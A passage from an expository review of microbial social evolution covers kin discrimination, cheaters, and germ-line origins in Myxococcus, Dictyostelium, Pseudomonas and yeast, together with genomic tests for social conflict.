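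Many of the colonies no longer merged. *Researchers uncover new clues to help explain kin discrimination* (2015) reports incompatibility in about two-thirds of cases after growth under different conditions and about half after growth under the same conditions. Adapting to different surroundings may make incompatibility more likely, but it evidently isn't necessary. The team sequenced the genomes and found no single mutation that could explain all the cases.

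In *Evolution of Kin Discrimination*, Taylor reports that Velicer, who led the work, sees the incompatibility as a by-product of independent evolution. A similar process can split one animal species into two. Within a population, selection removes new mutations that clash with the genes already there. It cannot remove mutations that would clash only with genes in another, isolated population, so these accumulate, and the clash appears only when the populations meet.

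For example, suppose cells stick together using two matching surface molecules. In one line, a mutation alters the first molecule and a later mutation changes the second to fit it. In another line, the pair changes in a different way. Cells within each line still stick together as well as before, but cells from different lines no longer match.

Jahan, Scott and colleagues, in *Testing the coordination hypothesis*, are less sure that selection played no part. They point out that the *Myxococcus* lines could swarm together and form fruiting bodies while they were evolving, so selection might have favoured resistance to cheaters that arose within a line. But Nair, Fiegna and Velicer (2018), in *Indirect evolution of social fitness inequalities and facultative social exploitation*, used many of the same populations and write that starvation never prompted them to fruit. Cheating on spore production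 is therefore an unlikely cause, though cheating during swarming is harder to exclude because cells also cooperate when they swarm.

In nature, a strain can become incompatible with its closest relatives at once by picking up a toxin gene, without the slow accumulation of mutations that probably separated the laboratory lines. *Aggregative chimeric multicellularity in the absence of lethal kin discrimination* describes *Myxococcus* from a patch of forest soil 16 centimetres square. Some of these bacteria were nearly identical genetically but did not merge, because they carried different toxin genes in stretches of DNA left behind by viruses. Disabling the toxins ended the killing between them.

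### Exploitation as a by-product

Failing to merge does not necessarily benefit either line. Nair and colleagues asked whether populations that had evolved separately could also produce winners and losers when their cells starved together. After 18 two-week cycles of spreading across agar, only 59 of the 136 populations they examined could still form visible fruiting bodies, and spore production in those 59 ranged from about a thousand to about a hundred million. The ability to fruit had often decayed without selection to maintain it.

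The researchers formed 15 pairs of clones from these 59 populations. The two clones in each pair made about the same number of spores when alone, but one developed fast and the other slowly. If neither affected the other, an equal mixture should have produced about equal numbers of spores from each.

Instead, the winner typically made about 13 times as many spores as the loser. It also made about four times as many as it did alone, while the losers made fewer on average. In three of the pairs, the winner's output appeared to rise more than tenfold. The winners therefore benefited from the losers' presence, and many of them were what biologists who study amoebae call facultative cheaters.

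The slow-developing clone won in 12 of the 15 pairs. Nair and colleagues had expected fast developers to win, since they might reach the signals and other shared resources first. Winners may respond more strongly to signals from their neighbours, or they may release something that harms those neighbours.

In some pairs, the two competitors had slightly different ancestors. The experiment began with six closely related strains, some of which lacked a gene for one of the cells' two ways of moving, and half of which were resistant to an antibiotic. After subtracting the differences between these ancestors, Nair and colleagues still found that winners had about an eightfold advantage, so most of the inequality had evolved during the experiment.

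For four of the pairs, the researchers also mixed each clone with its ancestor. All eight clones outcompeted the ancestor for places among the spores, including the four that lost to other evolved clones. Selection for spreading across agar had apparently made cells better competitors during starvation as a side effect. Comparing each clone with its ancestor correctly predicted the winner in every pair, but in two pairs the winner's advantage was much smaller than predicted. In those pairs, the outcome also depended on how the two clones affected each other.

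None of these clones evolved by exploiting its opponent, because the two had never met. Each mutation was either neutral or favoured for other reasons, and the exploitation appeared only when the experimenters brought the lines together. Conflict between descendants of one clone can therefore follow from divergence alone, without selection for cheating.

Founding each group from one cell protects against cheating by separating a new cheater from its victims, but it doesn't keep groups compatible with each other. If these groups never mix, they will keep diverging, and the incompatibility will appear only if they later come together. Regular mixing would let selection remove mutations that make lines incompatible, but it would also give cheaters a steady supply of cooperators to exploit.

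The cause is similarly uncertain in wild amoebae, which tend to separate from genetically distant cells and mix more with close relatives. *Kin Discrimination Increases with Genetic Distance in a Social Amoeba* gives two explanations, which could both be true. The genes that control mixing may have diverged by chance or through adaptation to different places, or selection may have favoured cells that avoided unfamiliar cells that might cheat. The pattern of separation alone doesn't show which occurred, so lines with a known history are especially useful.

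### Divergence can also block cheating

Evolving apart sometimes protects cooperators from cheaters. In *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022) use the term "cheating range" for the set of strains a cheater can exploit, by analogy with a parasite's host range. Their *csgA* cheater could not exploit any of the 23 wild strains they tested.

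The researchers then tested nine cooperative clones from the laboratory lines that had evolved separately. None had more than 20 new mutations, and none had been exposed to this cheater or had needed to make spores while evolving. The cheater still did worse against eight of the nine than against their common ancestor. It had no advantage over two of them, which differed from the ancestor by only ten mutations each, and it appeared to lose to both. Schaal and colleagues conclude that tens of mutations, rather than hundreds or thousands, can be enough to stop a cheater from exploiting a cooperator.

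Nair and colleagues found the reverse, but both results could come from the same process. Random changes in how cells signal and respond will make some strangers easier to exploit and others harder, depending on the pair. A clone that escapes one cheater may be vulnerable to another.

Divergence can even determine whether a mutation produces a cheater. Schaal and colleagues disrupted *csgA* at the same point in a laboratory strain and in four wild ones. The laboratory mutant still made plenty of spores by itself, but the four wild mutants made at most about 1% as many as their parents. Each wild mutant recovered when mixed with its cooperating parent, but none significantly outcompeted it. A list of genes that can produce cheaters in one strain may therefore be a poor guide to another strain of the same species.

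### A test of coordination in amoebae

Jahan, Scott and colleagues tested whether mixing diverged cells harms a group even when no cell exploits another. Lewis Wolpert and Eörs Szathmáry had suggested in 2002 that complex bodies develop from single cells partly because cells can form reliable patterns only if they all follow the same rules. If bodies formed from assorted cells, a new mutation might end up in the liver in one generation and the brain in the next, and it could spread only if it worked well enough in every tissue where it ended up.

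Jahan, Scott and colleagues call this the coordination hypothesis. It predicts that a mixture of two lines will do worse than the average of the two and, in the worst case, worse than either line alone. In that case, a beneficial mutation would have trouble spreading, because until every member of a group carried it, the group would be mixed and would do worse than groups without it.

Researchers tested this with ten wild strains of *Dictyostelium*, each with three descendant lines. Experimenters had moved these lines to fresh food 30 times, over at least 200 cell divisions, and always before they starved. The cells therefore never gathered into a slug and could not have evolved ways to exploit one another in one. Selection on recognition was also unlikely, because the genes that amoebae use to recognize relatives are active only in the social stage.

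The researchers mixed each descendant with its ancestor in equal numbers and placed the cells in a line at one side of a plate. They wrapped the plate in foil with a pinhole opposite the line and left it for eight days. Slugs crawl towards light, which in soil would bring them closer to the surface, where animals can spread their spores. The researchers then counted the fruiting bodies, measured how far the slugs had travelled, and compared each mixture with the average of its two strains.

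Slugs made by mixing diverged descendants of one ancestor showed no loss of coordination in the number of fruiting bodies, the proportion that had migrated, or the distance travelled, whether or not the analysis included slugs that had stayed put. Mixing three descendants of the same ancestor, which should have increased the genetic differences, also had no effect. In earlier experiments, however, slugs made from several wild strains travelled less far than clonal slugs of the same size. Since divergence alone did not have this effect here, the cause may be competition between wild strains, or weaker adhesion between cells that don't recognize each other.

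The mixtures made more spores in total than the average of their two strains, but a smaller share of those spores came from slugs that had migrated than in either strain alone. Jahan, Scott and colleagues interpret this smaller share as a failure of coordination, in which fewer cells both migrate and become spores.

However, the number of spores from migrating slugs did not fall measurably. Their share fell largely because the fruiting bodies that had stayed at the starting line made more spores. Whether this is a loss depends on where the extra spores came from. If they came from cells that should have become stalk, the fruiting bodies may have been worse at spreading them, but the researchers could not count stalk cells. They note that the descendant lines had evolved to make more spores but had become worse at migrating and cheating, which suggests that higher spore production can be a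 sign of decay.

The lines may also have had too little time to diverge. Hall and colleagues estimated a minimum rate of 0.0019 mutations per genome per generation for most traits. At that rate, a line would collect only about half a mutation affecting any one trait in 250 divisions. Migration and spore production had changed, so not all the lines were still identical to their ancestors, but many pairs may have had few differences that could cause conflict. By comparison, the *Myxococcus* clones that escaped the cheater had ten mutations each, and cells of that species cooperate in feeding and moving as well as in fruiting.

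## Experiments in which cheater cells became a germ line

In the amoeba and *Myxococcus* experiments, cheaters spread, died out or met resistance, and the best outcome for the group was to survive them. The biologist Paul Rainey and colleagues have asked whether cheaters could instead help groups reproduce. They work with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that normally lives as separate swimming cells.

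### A mat that sinks under its cheaters

When *P. fluorescens* grows in an undisturbed glass vial of broth, the cells soon use up the oxygen everywhere except near the surface. Within days, mutants appear that produce too much cellulose. *A Mechanistic Explanation Linking Adaptive Mutation, Niche Change, and Fitness Advantage* (Spiers, 2014) suggests that the bacterium normally uses cellulose to cling to plants and soil. In the vial, the cellulose glues daughter cells together after they divide. They spread across the surface, where oxygen is plentiful, in a layer one cell thick, fasten themselves to the glass and then build up a thick mat. Making the glue is a burden on each cell, but no cell could stay at the surface alone.

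A mat grows from a single cell, so it starts as a pure clone. Further mutations then stop some of its cells from making glue. These cells are obligate cheaters, because they get oxygen from their place in the mat but can't build a mat themselves. They also divide faster than the sticky cells, as the fast-growing amoeba cheater did. The mat doesn't float by itself, and the cheaters add weight to it without adding strength, so it eventually sinks.

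On agar, sticky cells form wrinkled colonies and non-sticky cells form smooth ones, which makes the two types easy to count.

### Cheaters as seeds

Mats have no obvious way to reproduce. Shaking the vial breaks a mat into pieces that don't rejoin. Some mats may last longer than others, but selection can't build on that advantage if the longer-lasting mats leave no offspring.

Rainey and Kerr propose in *Cheats as first propagules* (2010) that cheaters could solve this problem. Smooth cells can swim, so they can leave a sinking mat and reach a new site. If one then mutates back to making glue, it can start a new mat. In this cycle, the smooth cells would serve as a germ line and the sticky cells, which die with their mat, as soma. The return mutation is more likely than it sounds, because changes in many different genes can turn glue production on or off.

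A life cycle that depends on lucky mutations may seem a poor basis for heredity. Rainey and Kerr reply that the rate of mutation between the two types is itself heritable, and that it affects both how long a mat lasts and how many cheaters it releases. In their model, a sticky cell leaves an average of four offspring per time step and a smooth cell six. With the values they chose, a mat of *m* sticky and *c* smooth cells collapses during a time step with probability

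1 − *e*<sup>−(*m* + 10*c*)/1,000,000</sup>

A mat of 100,000 sticky cells has about a 10% chance of collapsing. If half of its cells were smooth, the chance would be about 42%.

The best mutation rate depends on how often empty sites are available for new mats. If they are always available, a high rate is best, because the mat releases cheaters early and its descendants multiply quickly. If they are rare, a lower rate is better, because the mat lives longer and contains more cheaters when it sinks. Selection among mats could therefore adjust how often cheaters arise, instead of simply minimizing it.

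### Two life cycles

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues tested the proposal by making cheaters the only link between one mat and the next. They founded each mat from a single sticky colony. After six days, they checked that the mat was intact, shook the vial and spread a sample on agar. They transferred only the smooth colonies to a fresh vial. Three days later, they took another sample and picked one colony of the most common sticky type to found the next mat. A line died out if its mat collapsed, if the first sample contained no smooth cells, or if the second contained no sticky ones.

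In a first trial, 120 lines went through this cycle independently. All had died out by the sixth generation, mainly because they had too few cheaters on day six.

For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line died, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. This let successful mats have more than one offspring, so a trait that helped a line complete the cycle could spread. About five lines per population died in each generation, but all 15 populations survived for ten generations.

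Another 120 lines followed the same schedule, except that the researchers discarded the smooth cells and carried sticky ones through both phases. This cheat-purging cycle is closer to the usual single-cell bottleneck, in which a cooperator founds the next group.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues then compared one sticky clone from each population with 15 sticky mutants newly derived from the original strain. Each clone competed with a marked strain through one full life cycle. They measured mat fitness as the clone's share of the new mats at the end of the cycle, and cell fitness as the total number of cells, sticky and smooth, in a mat after the first six days.

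In the cycle that used cheaters, mats became fitter while cells became less fit. In the cycle that purged cheaters, both became fitter, and the cells' improvement was enough to explain the mats' improvement. The mats' gain in the cheater cycle was only just statistically significant in the original analysis (*p* = 0.039), though a later paper by some of the same researchers reports a much clearer difference.

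The lines that used cheaters had improved mainly at switching between the two types. They produced smooth cells earlier and more reliably, and were most likely to contain them around day six, when the researchers collected them. The smooth cells grew no faster than before. In the cheat-purging lines, smooth cells became rarer and took longer to appear, so these lines may have started to evolve a way to suppress cheaters.

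The comparison between the two cycles is imperfect because a cheat-purging line could not die for lack of smooth cells, the main cause of death in the first trial of the other cycle. Fewer cheat-purging lines may therefore have died, leaving less opportunity for selection among mats. But this can't explain why cheater production changed in opposite directions in the two cycles.

### A switch built from a copying error

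The most successful line, number 17, had evolved a simple genetic switch. After about ten generations it had gained 53 mutations, many more than the two per generation that the life cycle required. One had damaged *mutS*, a gene that helps cells correct errors when they copy DNA. Without a working *mutS*, cells are especially likely to add or drop a letter in a run of repeated Gs.

One such run, seven Gs long, lies in a gene called *wspR*, which controls glue production. The gene works with seven Gs, and the cell is sticky. An eighth G changes how all the following letters are read, so the gene stops working and the cell becomes smooth. Descendants that lose the extra G are sticky again. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues repaired *mutS*, the line switched more slowly and less reliably.

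The switch also depended on earlier mutations. Some had left *wspR* permanently active, and others had blocked other ways of becoming sticky. The switch arose in only one line, then took over all eight vials of that population. The other populations must have improved in other ways.

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, put line 17 through ten more generations, with the switch and with *mutS* repaired. They used ordinary vials and vials about twice as wide, in which mats were much more likely to collapse. In the ordinary vials, lines with the switch seldom died, while lines with *mutS* repaired often did.

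In the wide vials, the lines without the switch came close to extinction. In the second generation, one of them acquired a mutation in *mutL*, another gene for correcting copying errors, and became much better at switching. Every line that survived to the end descended from it. Doulcier and colleagues reversed the mutation and confirmed that it was the main cause of the improvement. They calculate that all these lines would have died out by the third generation without it.

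However, lines that already had the switch became worse at completing the life cycle in ordinary vials. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that too few lines were dying for selection among mats to have much effect, so selection among cells within each line gradually eroded the traits that mats needed. If they are right, this kind of germ line needs continuing competition between groups to last.

A similar mechanism evolved in a separate experiment. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) required bacterial lines to evolve back and forth between two states to survive. In some lines, one small region of DNA became extremely prone to mutation, which made switching fast and reversible. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* reports a mutation rate there of up to 10,000 times the original.

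### Mixing the cheaters from different mats

The 2014 experiment kept smooth cells from different mats separate. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, report a third treatment, run at the same time as the other two. They pooled the smooth cells from all the surviving mats in a population and used the mixture to start all eight vials of the three-day phase. Each new mat still grew from a single sticky cell.

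| Life cycle | Success of mats | Number of cells in a mat | Switching between types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaters as seeds, lines separate | Rose | Fell | Rose greatly |
| Cheaters as seeds, lines mixed | No clear change | Rose | Rose slightly |
| Cheaters discarded | Rose | Rose | Fell |

Mixing meant that a lineage now had to outnumber its rivals from other mats to get into the next generation, because the researchers picked the most common sticky type in each vial at the end of the three days. Among the original sticky strains, those that reached high numbers tended to be poor at switching (the correlation between the two traits was −0.7). Selection for numbers therefore held back the improvement in switching.

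Mixing also made the mats more alike. If one mat happened to produce smooth cells early, its descendants could dominate the pool and start most of the new mats. Selection among mats then had little variation to act on. Rose and colleagues inferred this loss of variation from the mats' similar appearance and did not measure it directly.

Sticky cells became more numerous in the experiment, but the measured growth rate of smooth cells hardly changed, so the experiment did not show that cells had evolved to divide faster. Growth rate did rise with mixing in a computer model in which faster-growing lineages were worse at switching. Over 20 cycles, it increased rapidly while switching stayed about the same. Without mixing, growth rate slowly declined and switching improved.

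This result shows that a single-cell bottleneck has limits. Every mat began as a pure clone, yet the cells evolved differently in the two treatments because of what happened between one mat and the next. The *Neurospora* lines that could fuse had shown the same limit. Rose and colleagues suggest that competition between cells from different groups may be one reason social amoebae have stayed relatively simple. Most animals have less of this competition because their young are already multicellular when they leave the parent, or because their germ cells multiply little on their own.

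### The imposed life cycle

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the researchers carried out much of the reproduction themselves. They separated the two cell types, decided when each phase ended, moved the cells to fresh vials and replaced dead lines with copies of living ones. The mats evolved to do well in a life cycle that the researchers had imposed.

Rainey and his co-workers answer that something outside the group has to provide a means of reproduction at first, because an explanation of how groups came to reproduce can't start with groups that already do. They call this help ecological scaffolding, and illustrate it with a pond full of reeds. Each reed supports one mat, and the gaps between reeds keep the mats separate. When a mat sinks, swimming cells from another mat can colonize the empty reed. The pond would then do what the researchers did with vials, and traits that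 evolved with this help might later allow groups to reproduce without it.

This is a good reply to the objection that the experiment builds in the result it is meant to explain, but it is weaker as evidence about nature because the pond is a thought experiment. In open water, smooth cells from different mats would probably mix, and in the experiment mixing removed the gain in mats' success. Rose and colleagues suggest that a shortage of nutrients might keep the swimming cells too sparse to compete much. The laboratory results therefore make it plausible that cheaters could have become a germ line under fairly special conditions, but they don't show whether any living organism began this way.

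The procedure also restricted what could evolve. An animal produces germ cells and body cells by controlling which genes are active, without needing a new mutation for each type. Doulcier and colleagues acknowledge that such control was very unlikely to evolve while researchers selected cells by how their colonies looked on agar. They mention newer work in which researchers identify germ cells by their ability to disperse, and lines have switched between cell types through developmental control.

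### Can the fitness of a group separate from that of its cells?

A second dispute is over the claim that the fitness of mats had become "decoupled" from the fitness of their cells. Philosophers of biology distinguish between measuring a group's success by how many cells it contributes to the next generation and by how many new groups it founds. Hammerschmidt and colleagues took the opposite trends in mat and cell fitness as a sign that selection was beginning to shift from cells to groups. In a doctoral thesis on the same work, *The Evolution of Multicellularity*, Rose (2014) went further and called it the first experimental evidence of a major transition to a new kind of individual.

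In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) reject the comparison behind this claim. Their team was led by a philosopher and included three of the four researchers who wrote the 2014 paper. They point out that the original experiment measured the success of mats over a whole life cycle but counted cells after only the first six days. Measured over the same period and in the same conditions, mats and cells must have the same long-term growth rate, provided that the mix of group sizes becomes stable.

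For example, suppose that an ancestral mat grows to 10 billion cells and leaves one new mat per cycle, while an evolved mat grows to only 5 billion but leaves two. On day six of the first cycle, the evolved mat has half as many cells, so its cells would seem less fit if the count stopped there. Three cycles later, the ancestral line still has one mat and 10 billion cells, while the evolved line has eight mats and 40 billion cells. The number of evolved cells has doubled every cycle because the number of mats has.

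On this view, no fitness passed from cells to mats. The evolved lines had fewer cells in each mat but were better at switching, which gave their cells more descendants in the long run. The 2014 measurements stand, but they are evidence of a trade-off between two traits and don't by themselves establish that a new kind of individual had appeared.

Bourrat and colleagues propose a different sign of such a transition, a lineage's escape from the trade-off that constrained its ancestors. Two of the evolved *Pseudomonas* lineages seem to have escaped it, because their mats became more successful without losing cells. Two lineages are limited evidence, and they only tentatively suggest that a higher mutation rate let these lineages evolve faster than the rest.

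By the same reasoning, whether the smooth cells count as cheaters depends on the timescale. Within a six-day mat, they gain at the expense of the sticky cells and weaken the structure that supports them both. But sticky cells need them to persist over many cycles, because a lineage that produced no smooth cells would die with its first mat.

### Snowflake yeast

Some groups avoid the problem because of how they grow. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* describes a yeast that can evolve from single-celled ancestors in as little as seven days. It has lost the gene *ACE2*, so its daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. The cells form branching clusters, which break apart when crowding puts too much strain on the links between cells.

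Each piece that breaks off consists of one cell and its descendants. If a mutation arises near the tip of a branch, the first piece to break off may contain both normal and mutant cells. But the mutant's descendants are all on the same part of the branch, so further breaks soon leave them in separate clusters, with no normal cells to exploit. In a *Pseudomonas* mat, by contrast, smooth cells can spread among the sticky ones until the mat sinks.

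Snowflake yeast needs no policing or other adaptation against cheaters, because its branching shape separates mutants from other cells. Yeast cells that gather into clumps lack this protection. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes two laboratory yeasts that differ in only two genes. One forms snowflakes, which stay clonal, and the other forms clumps, which can include cells from different lineages.

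## Variation and conflict in wild microbial groups

Cheaters did well in the laboratory partly because experimenters kept mixing them with cooperators, fed them well and carried their spores to fresh food. Cells in soil may get none of this help. To find out whether conflict also occurs there, biologists have compared the members of wild fruiting bodies and searched the DNA of wild strains for traces of past conflict.

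### Ten fruiting bodies from Indiana

Kraemer and Velicer took soil from three woodlands in Indiana, waited for *Myxococcus* fruiting bodies to form on it, and grew 48 clones from each of ten fruiting bodies. They measured how fast the clones swarmed across soft agar and, for some clones, how many spores they made when grown alone.

In six of the ten fruiting bodies, clones differed in at least one of these traits. In the most varied fruiting body, most clones advanced about 4 millimetres a day, but some advanced 7 and others only 3. In five fruiting bodies, a minority of clones made unusually few spores, and the worst made no living spores.

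The differences had mostly arisen inside the groups. Kraemer and Velicer sequenced parts of six genes, five of which had six or seven versions across the ten fruiting bodies. In those five genes, only one clone carried a different version from its group-mates. Immigrants from other groups would have brought many more foreign versions. The variants probably did not arise in the laboratory. When the researchers put four clones from the most varied fruiting body through the same steps again, each clone's descendants swarmed and fruited like one another.

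The variants were not brand new either. Kraemer and Velicer estimate that even a fruiting body descended from one cell should contain at least dozens of mutants among its roughly 100,000 cells, but most would be far too rare to find. A variant must make up about 6% of the group for a sample of 48 clones to have a 95% chance of including it. At least four of the 48 clones from the most varied fruiting body were poor spore-makers, so their lineages had probably multiplied well beyond a single mutant cell. The exact shares in soil are uncertain, because some clones may have grown faster in the laboratory before the researchers sampled them.

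### Selection among close relatives

*Social genes are selection hotspots in kin groups of a soil microbe* (Wielgoss and colleagues, 2019) compared the genomes of 120 *Myxococcus* clones from six wild fruiting bodies to find out whether such variants spread by chance or by selection. Each fruiting body contained several lineages that had branched from one recent ancestor.

Kraemer and Velicer dated the branching from silent mutations, which change a DNA letter but not the protein the gene encodes. Selection has little effect on these mutations, so they build up at a fairly steady rate. Lineages in the same fruiting body had often separated more than 100 generations earlier. A single cell needs only about 17 rounds of division to produce 100,000 descendants, so these lineages must have stayed together through several rounds of growth, and probably of fruiting. The dates are rough because,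 at the mutation rate they assume, a lineage gains only about one mutation of any kind every 200 generations.

The mutations were concentrated in a few genes, which Wielgoss and colleagues call selection hotspots. If 100 mutations fell at random among 7,000 genes of equal length, the expected number of pairs in the same gene would be less than one, and three in one gene would be very unlikely. The repeated changes in the same genes therefore suggest that selection favoured them. The hotspots also tended to change in lineages where social traits such as swarming speed and spore production had changed.

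This is good evidence that selection acts on social traits even among near-clones. It also means these groups don't regularly start again from a single cell, so a new mutant can stay with its relatives for a hundred generations or more. That is long enough for the mutant to exploit them or for the lineages to adapt to one another.

### Do the variants cheat?

A poor spore-maker is a cheater only if it gains from its neighbours' work. The clones that made no spores alone must have formed them with some help from neighbours, because they survived when Kraemer and Velicer heated each fruiting body to kill every cell that was not a spore. But getting help does not show that these clones outcompeted their neighbours. Kraemer and Velicer say that the poor spore-makers may be cheaters, or may have become common by chance or because selection favoured some other trait.

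Later tests found more cooperation than conflict. *A social bacterium with versatile habits* (Keller, 2019) quotes Wielgoss as saying that behavioural studies of the same groups had found no disruptive cheating. *Group transformation* (La Fortezza, Schaal and Velicer, 2022) reports that clones from the same fruiting body made more spores together than alone, while mixing strains from different fruiting bodies reduced spore production. Wielgoss suggests that a varied group may cope better with changing conditions than a uniform one. The lineages may also differ in how they hunt, although nobody tested this.

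A mixed group can produce more spores than expected even when one clone is cheating. Suppose a good spore-maker produces 100 spores alone and a defective clone produces none. If neither affected the other, an equal mixture would produce 50. If the mixture instead produces 70, with 40 from the defective clone, the group has done better than expected, but the good spore-maker's output has fallen from 50 to 30. *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* (La Fortezza and Velicer, 2021) describes interactions between clones from the same fruiting body as often beneficial but sometimes antagonistic, so some exploitation remains possible.

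Clearer cases of wild cheating come from *Pseudomonas* and its shared iron-scavenging molecules. *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* cites a survey that found only eight cheaters among 345 natural isolates of one species, or about 2%. In the more diverse communities of soil and ponds, strains that make little or none of one such molecule are common, according to *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*. These strains probably descend from producers. Some have lost part of the necessary DNA, while others have the genes but hardly use them. They still have several kinds of receptor for taking up the molecule and can use what other strains release. This cheating is mostly between different strains, so it is weak evidence about conflict within a clone.

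### How conflict marks a genome

Biologists can't watch microbes compete in soil, so they also look for signs of past conflict in the microbes' genes. They compare how much a gene varies within a species with how much it differs between species.

| History of the gene | Variation within the species | Difference between species | Typical variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Low | High | Mostly new and rare |
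| Stable mixture of strategies | High | Not unusually high | Several common ones |
| Constant mutation, strong removal | Low | Low | Rare |
| Constant mutation, weak removal | High | High | Many rare ones, some harmful |

In an arms race, each successful variant replaces the one before it, which removes variation within the species but makes it diverge quickly from its relatives. Several variants stay common in a stable mixture, as in the snowdrift game, whereas a balance between mutation and selection keeps variants rare.

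One way to measure these patterns is to compare silent changes with changes that alter the protein. The direction of selection is

*DoS* = *D*<sub>n</sub> / (*D*<sub>n</sub> + *D*<sub>s</sub>) − *P*<sub>n</sub> / (*P*<sub>n</sub> + *P*<sub>s</sub>)

where *D* counts fixed differences between species, *P* counts variants within a species, and the subscripts n and s stand for protein-altering and silent. If 10 of 20 fixed differences alter the protein but only 4 of 20 variants do, *DoS* is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. A positive value suggests that selection has favoured new versions of the protein. A negative value can mean either a stable mixture or slightly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, so biologists also need to know how common the variants are.

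### Three studies of amoeba genes

Researchers have reached different conclusions about *Dictyostelium*. In *Genomic Signatures of Cooperation and Conflict in the Social Amoeba* (2015), Ostrowski, Shen and colleagues examined genes involved in cheating and the DNA around them. These regions varied more than usual within the species and differed less than usual between populations, but they had not diverged unusually far from those of other species. Ostrowski and colleagues conclude that conflict has led to a stalemate in which several variants persist.

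*Genetic signatures of microbial altruism and cheating in social amoebas* (2018) instead reports rapid adaptive evolution, which is closer to an arms race. It also finds a pattern of selection against harmful mutations that suggests stalk cells evolved mainly to help relatives rather than to reproduce.

A third study explained its results without conflict. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, by de Oliveira and colleagues, compared 67 wild strains. It identified 1,650 genes that amoebae use almost exclusively during the social stage. These genes varied more within the species and had changed faster than other genes, as one might expect from conflict. But silent sites showed the same pattern, and changes there are unlikely to produce different social strategies. The social genes also contained more mutations that cut a protein short, and common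 variants were no more frequent than in other genes.

De Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to disuse. Amoebae divide many times between rounds of fruiting, and selection can't act on a gene while it is inactive. If a gene matters in only one generation in ten, selection against a broken copy is on average a tenth as strong, so by the formula *u*/*s*, broken copies become ten times as common. Other genes that amoebae seldom use showed the same pattern, which supports this explanation.

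The 99 genes from the earlier search for cheater mutants did not differ from the rest of the genome, which contradicts the stalemate that Ostrowski and colleagues inferred. De Oliveira and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but they note that the 2015 study examined long stretches of DNA that usually contain several genes, and apparently did not correct for running many statistical tests. They object more specifically to the 2018 study's evidence for rapid evolution, which came from genes that change their activity in chimeras. Of those genes, 44% were social-stage genes, compared with about 12% of the comparison genes, so disuse alone would make the group look unusual.

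Disuse therefore seems the best explanation for the overall pattern. That explanation also weakens Strassmann and Queller's 2011 argument that rapid change in social genes is a sign that amoebae actively limit conflict. But averages over hundreds of genes could hide a few that conflict has shaped, as de Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge. Studying the 99 cheater genes may also miss conflict, because wild strains may compete through changes in other genes.

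In the models described earlier, imperfect relatedness weakens selection on helping genes, much as disuse does. Belcher, Dewar and colleagues (2023), in *Signatures of kin selection in a natural population*, tested this in the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by comparing genes for cooperative traits with genes for private traits. The cooperative genes varied more and had diverged further. Disuse is a less likely explanation because the cells used both kinds of trait equally often. *How social is social resistance?* describes similar results in *Pseudomonas* and notes that relatedness among interacting bacteria is often estimated at about 0.8. These patterns are evidence of cooperation between relatives. They are consistent with selection slowly removing harmful mutations, and do not require any cheater strain to have lasted.

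### Winning without cheating

Many claims of facultative cheating in the wild are based on strains that make equal numbers of spores alone but unequal numbers when mixed. *Nonadaptive processes can create the appearance of facultative cheating in microbes* (smith, Van Dyken and Velicer 2014) shows that this pattern can arise even if selection has never favoured cheating.

Suppose a patch has enough food for 100 spores, and each of two strains makes 100 spores when it grows there alone. If one strain divides faster, it may take 60% of the food in a mixture and make 60 spores to the other's 40. The faster strain would look like a cheater from the spore counts, even though neither strain did less than its share of any shared work.

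High relatedness makes such differences more likely. In a clonal group, a slow-growing cell loses food only to its relatives, and the group still makes 100 spores. Selection therefore does little to remove mutations that slow growth, so they accumulate. When two strains later meet, the winner may simply be the one with fewer of these mutations. The slow strain even appears altruistic under Hamilton's rule, although it has no cooperative trait, because it reproduces less and leaves food for its neighbours.

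Most mixing tests begin after the food has run out, which reduces the importance of growth. But smith and colleagues suggest that mutations delaying spore formation could have a similar effect in *Myxococcus*. Nair and colleagues show in their experiment on separately evolved lines that large inequalities can arise without selection for exploitation.

Counting spores also leaves out other ways to survive. Some starving amoebae never join a slug, and La Fortezza, Schaal and Velicer note that these loners can start dividing again sooner if food returns. A strain that leaves more loners will seem less successful than it is if researchers count only its spores. Spores may also differ in quality. If one strain makes 60 spores and half germinate, while another makes 40 and three-quarters germinate, each ends up with 30 living descendants. Kalathera and colleagues found this kind of trade-off between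 spore number and germination among wild *Myxococcus* strains.

*Lack of Ecological and Life History Context Can Create the Illusion* models amoebae that affect one another only by competing for food. Even so, some strains make more spores than others in a mixture. The paper proposes measuring success over a full cycle of growth and starvation, because strains that starve together in nature must also have fed together. This would be a fairer test, though a strain that grew faster would still do better without cheating.

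### Abilities lost in the laboratory

In *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum*, Larsen, Jahan and colleagues (2023) tried to answer these doubts with a different kind of evidence. If wild amoebae have adapted to social conflict, they should lose some of those adaptations when conflict no longer matters. As in the coordination test described earlier, the lines came from ten wild strains and could not fruit as they evolved. Larsen and colleagues then mixed the ancestors and their descendants in equal numbers with an unrelated strain.

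| Trait | Ancestors | Descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spores in the mixture | 54.3% | 51.1% |
| Distance that slugs travelled | 4.0 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Cells produced in 48 hours | 190 million | 240 million |

The last two traits served as controls. Slug travel was expected to decay because the amoebae no longer needed it, while growth was not. Both predictions were correct, and the share of spores in mixtures fell as slug travel did. Larsen and colleagues conclude that amoebae probably do cheat in nature, although the lines may instead have lost some of their resistance to cheating.

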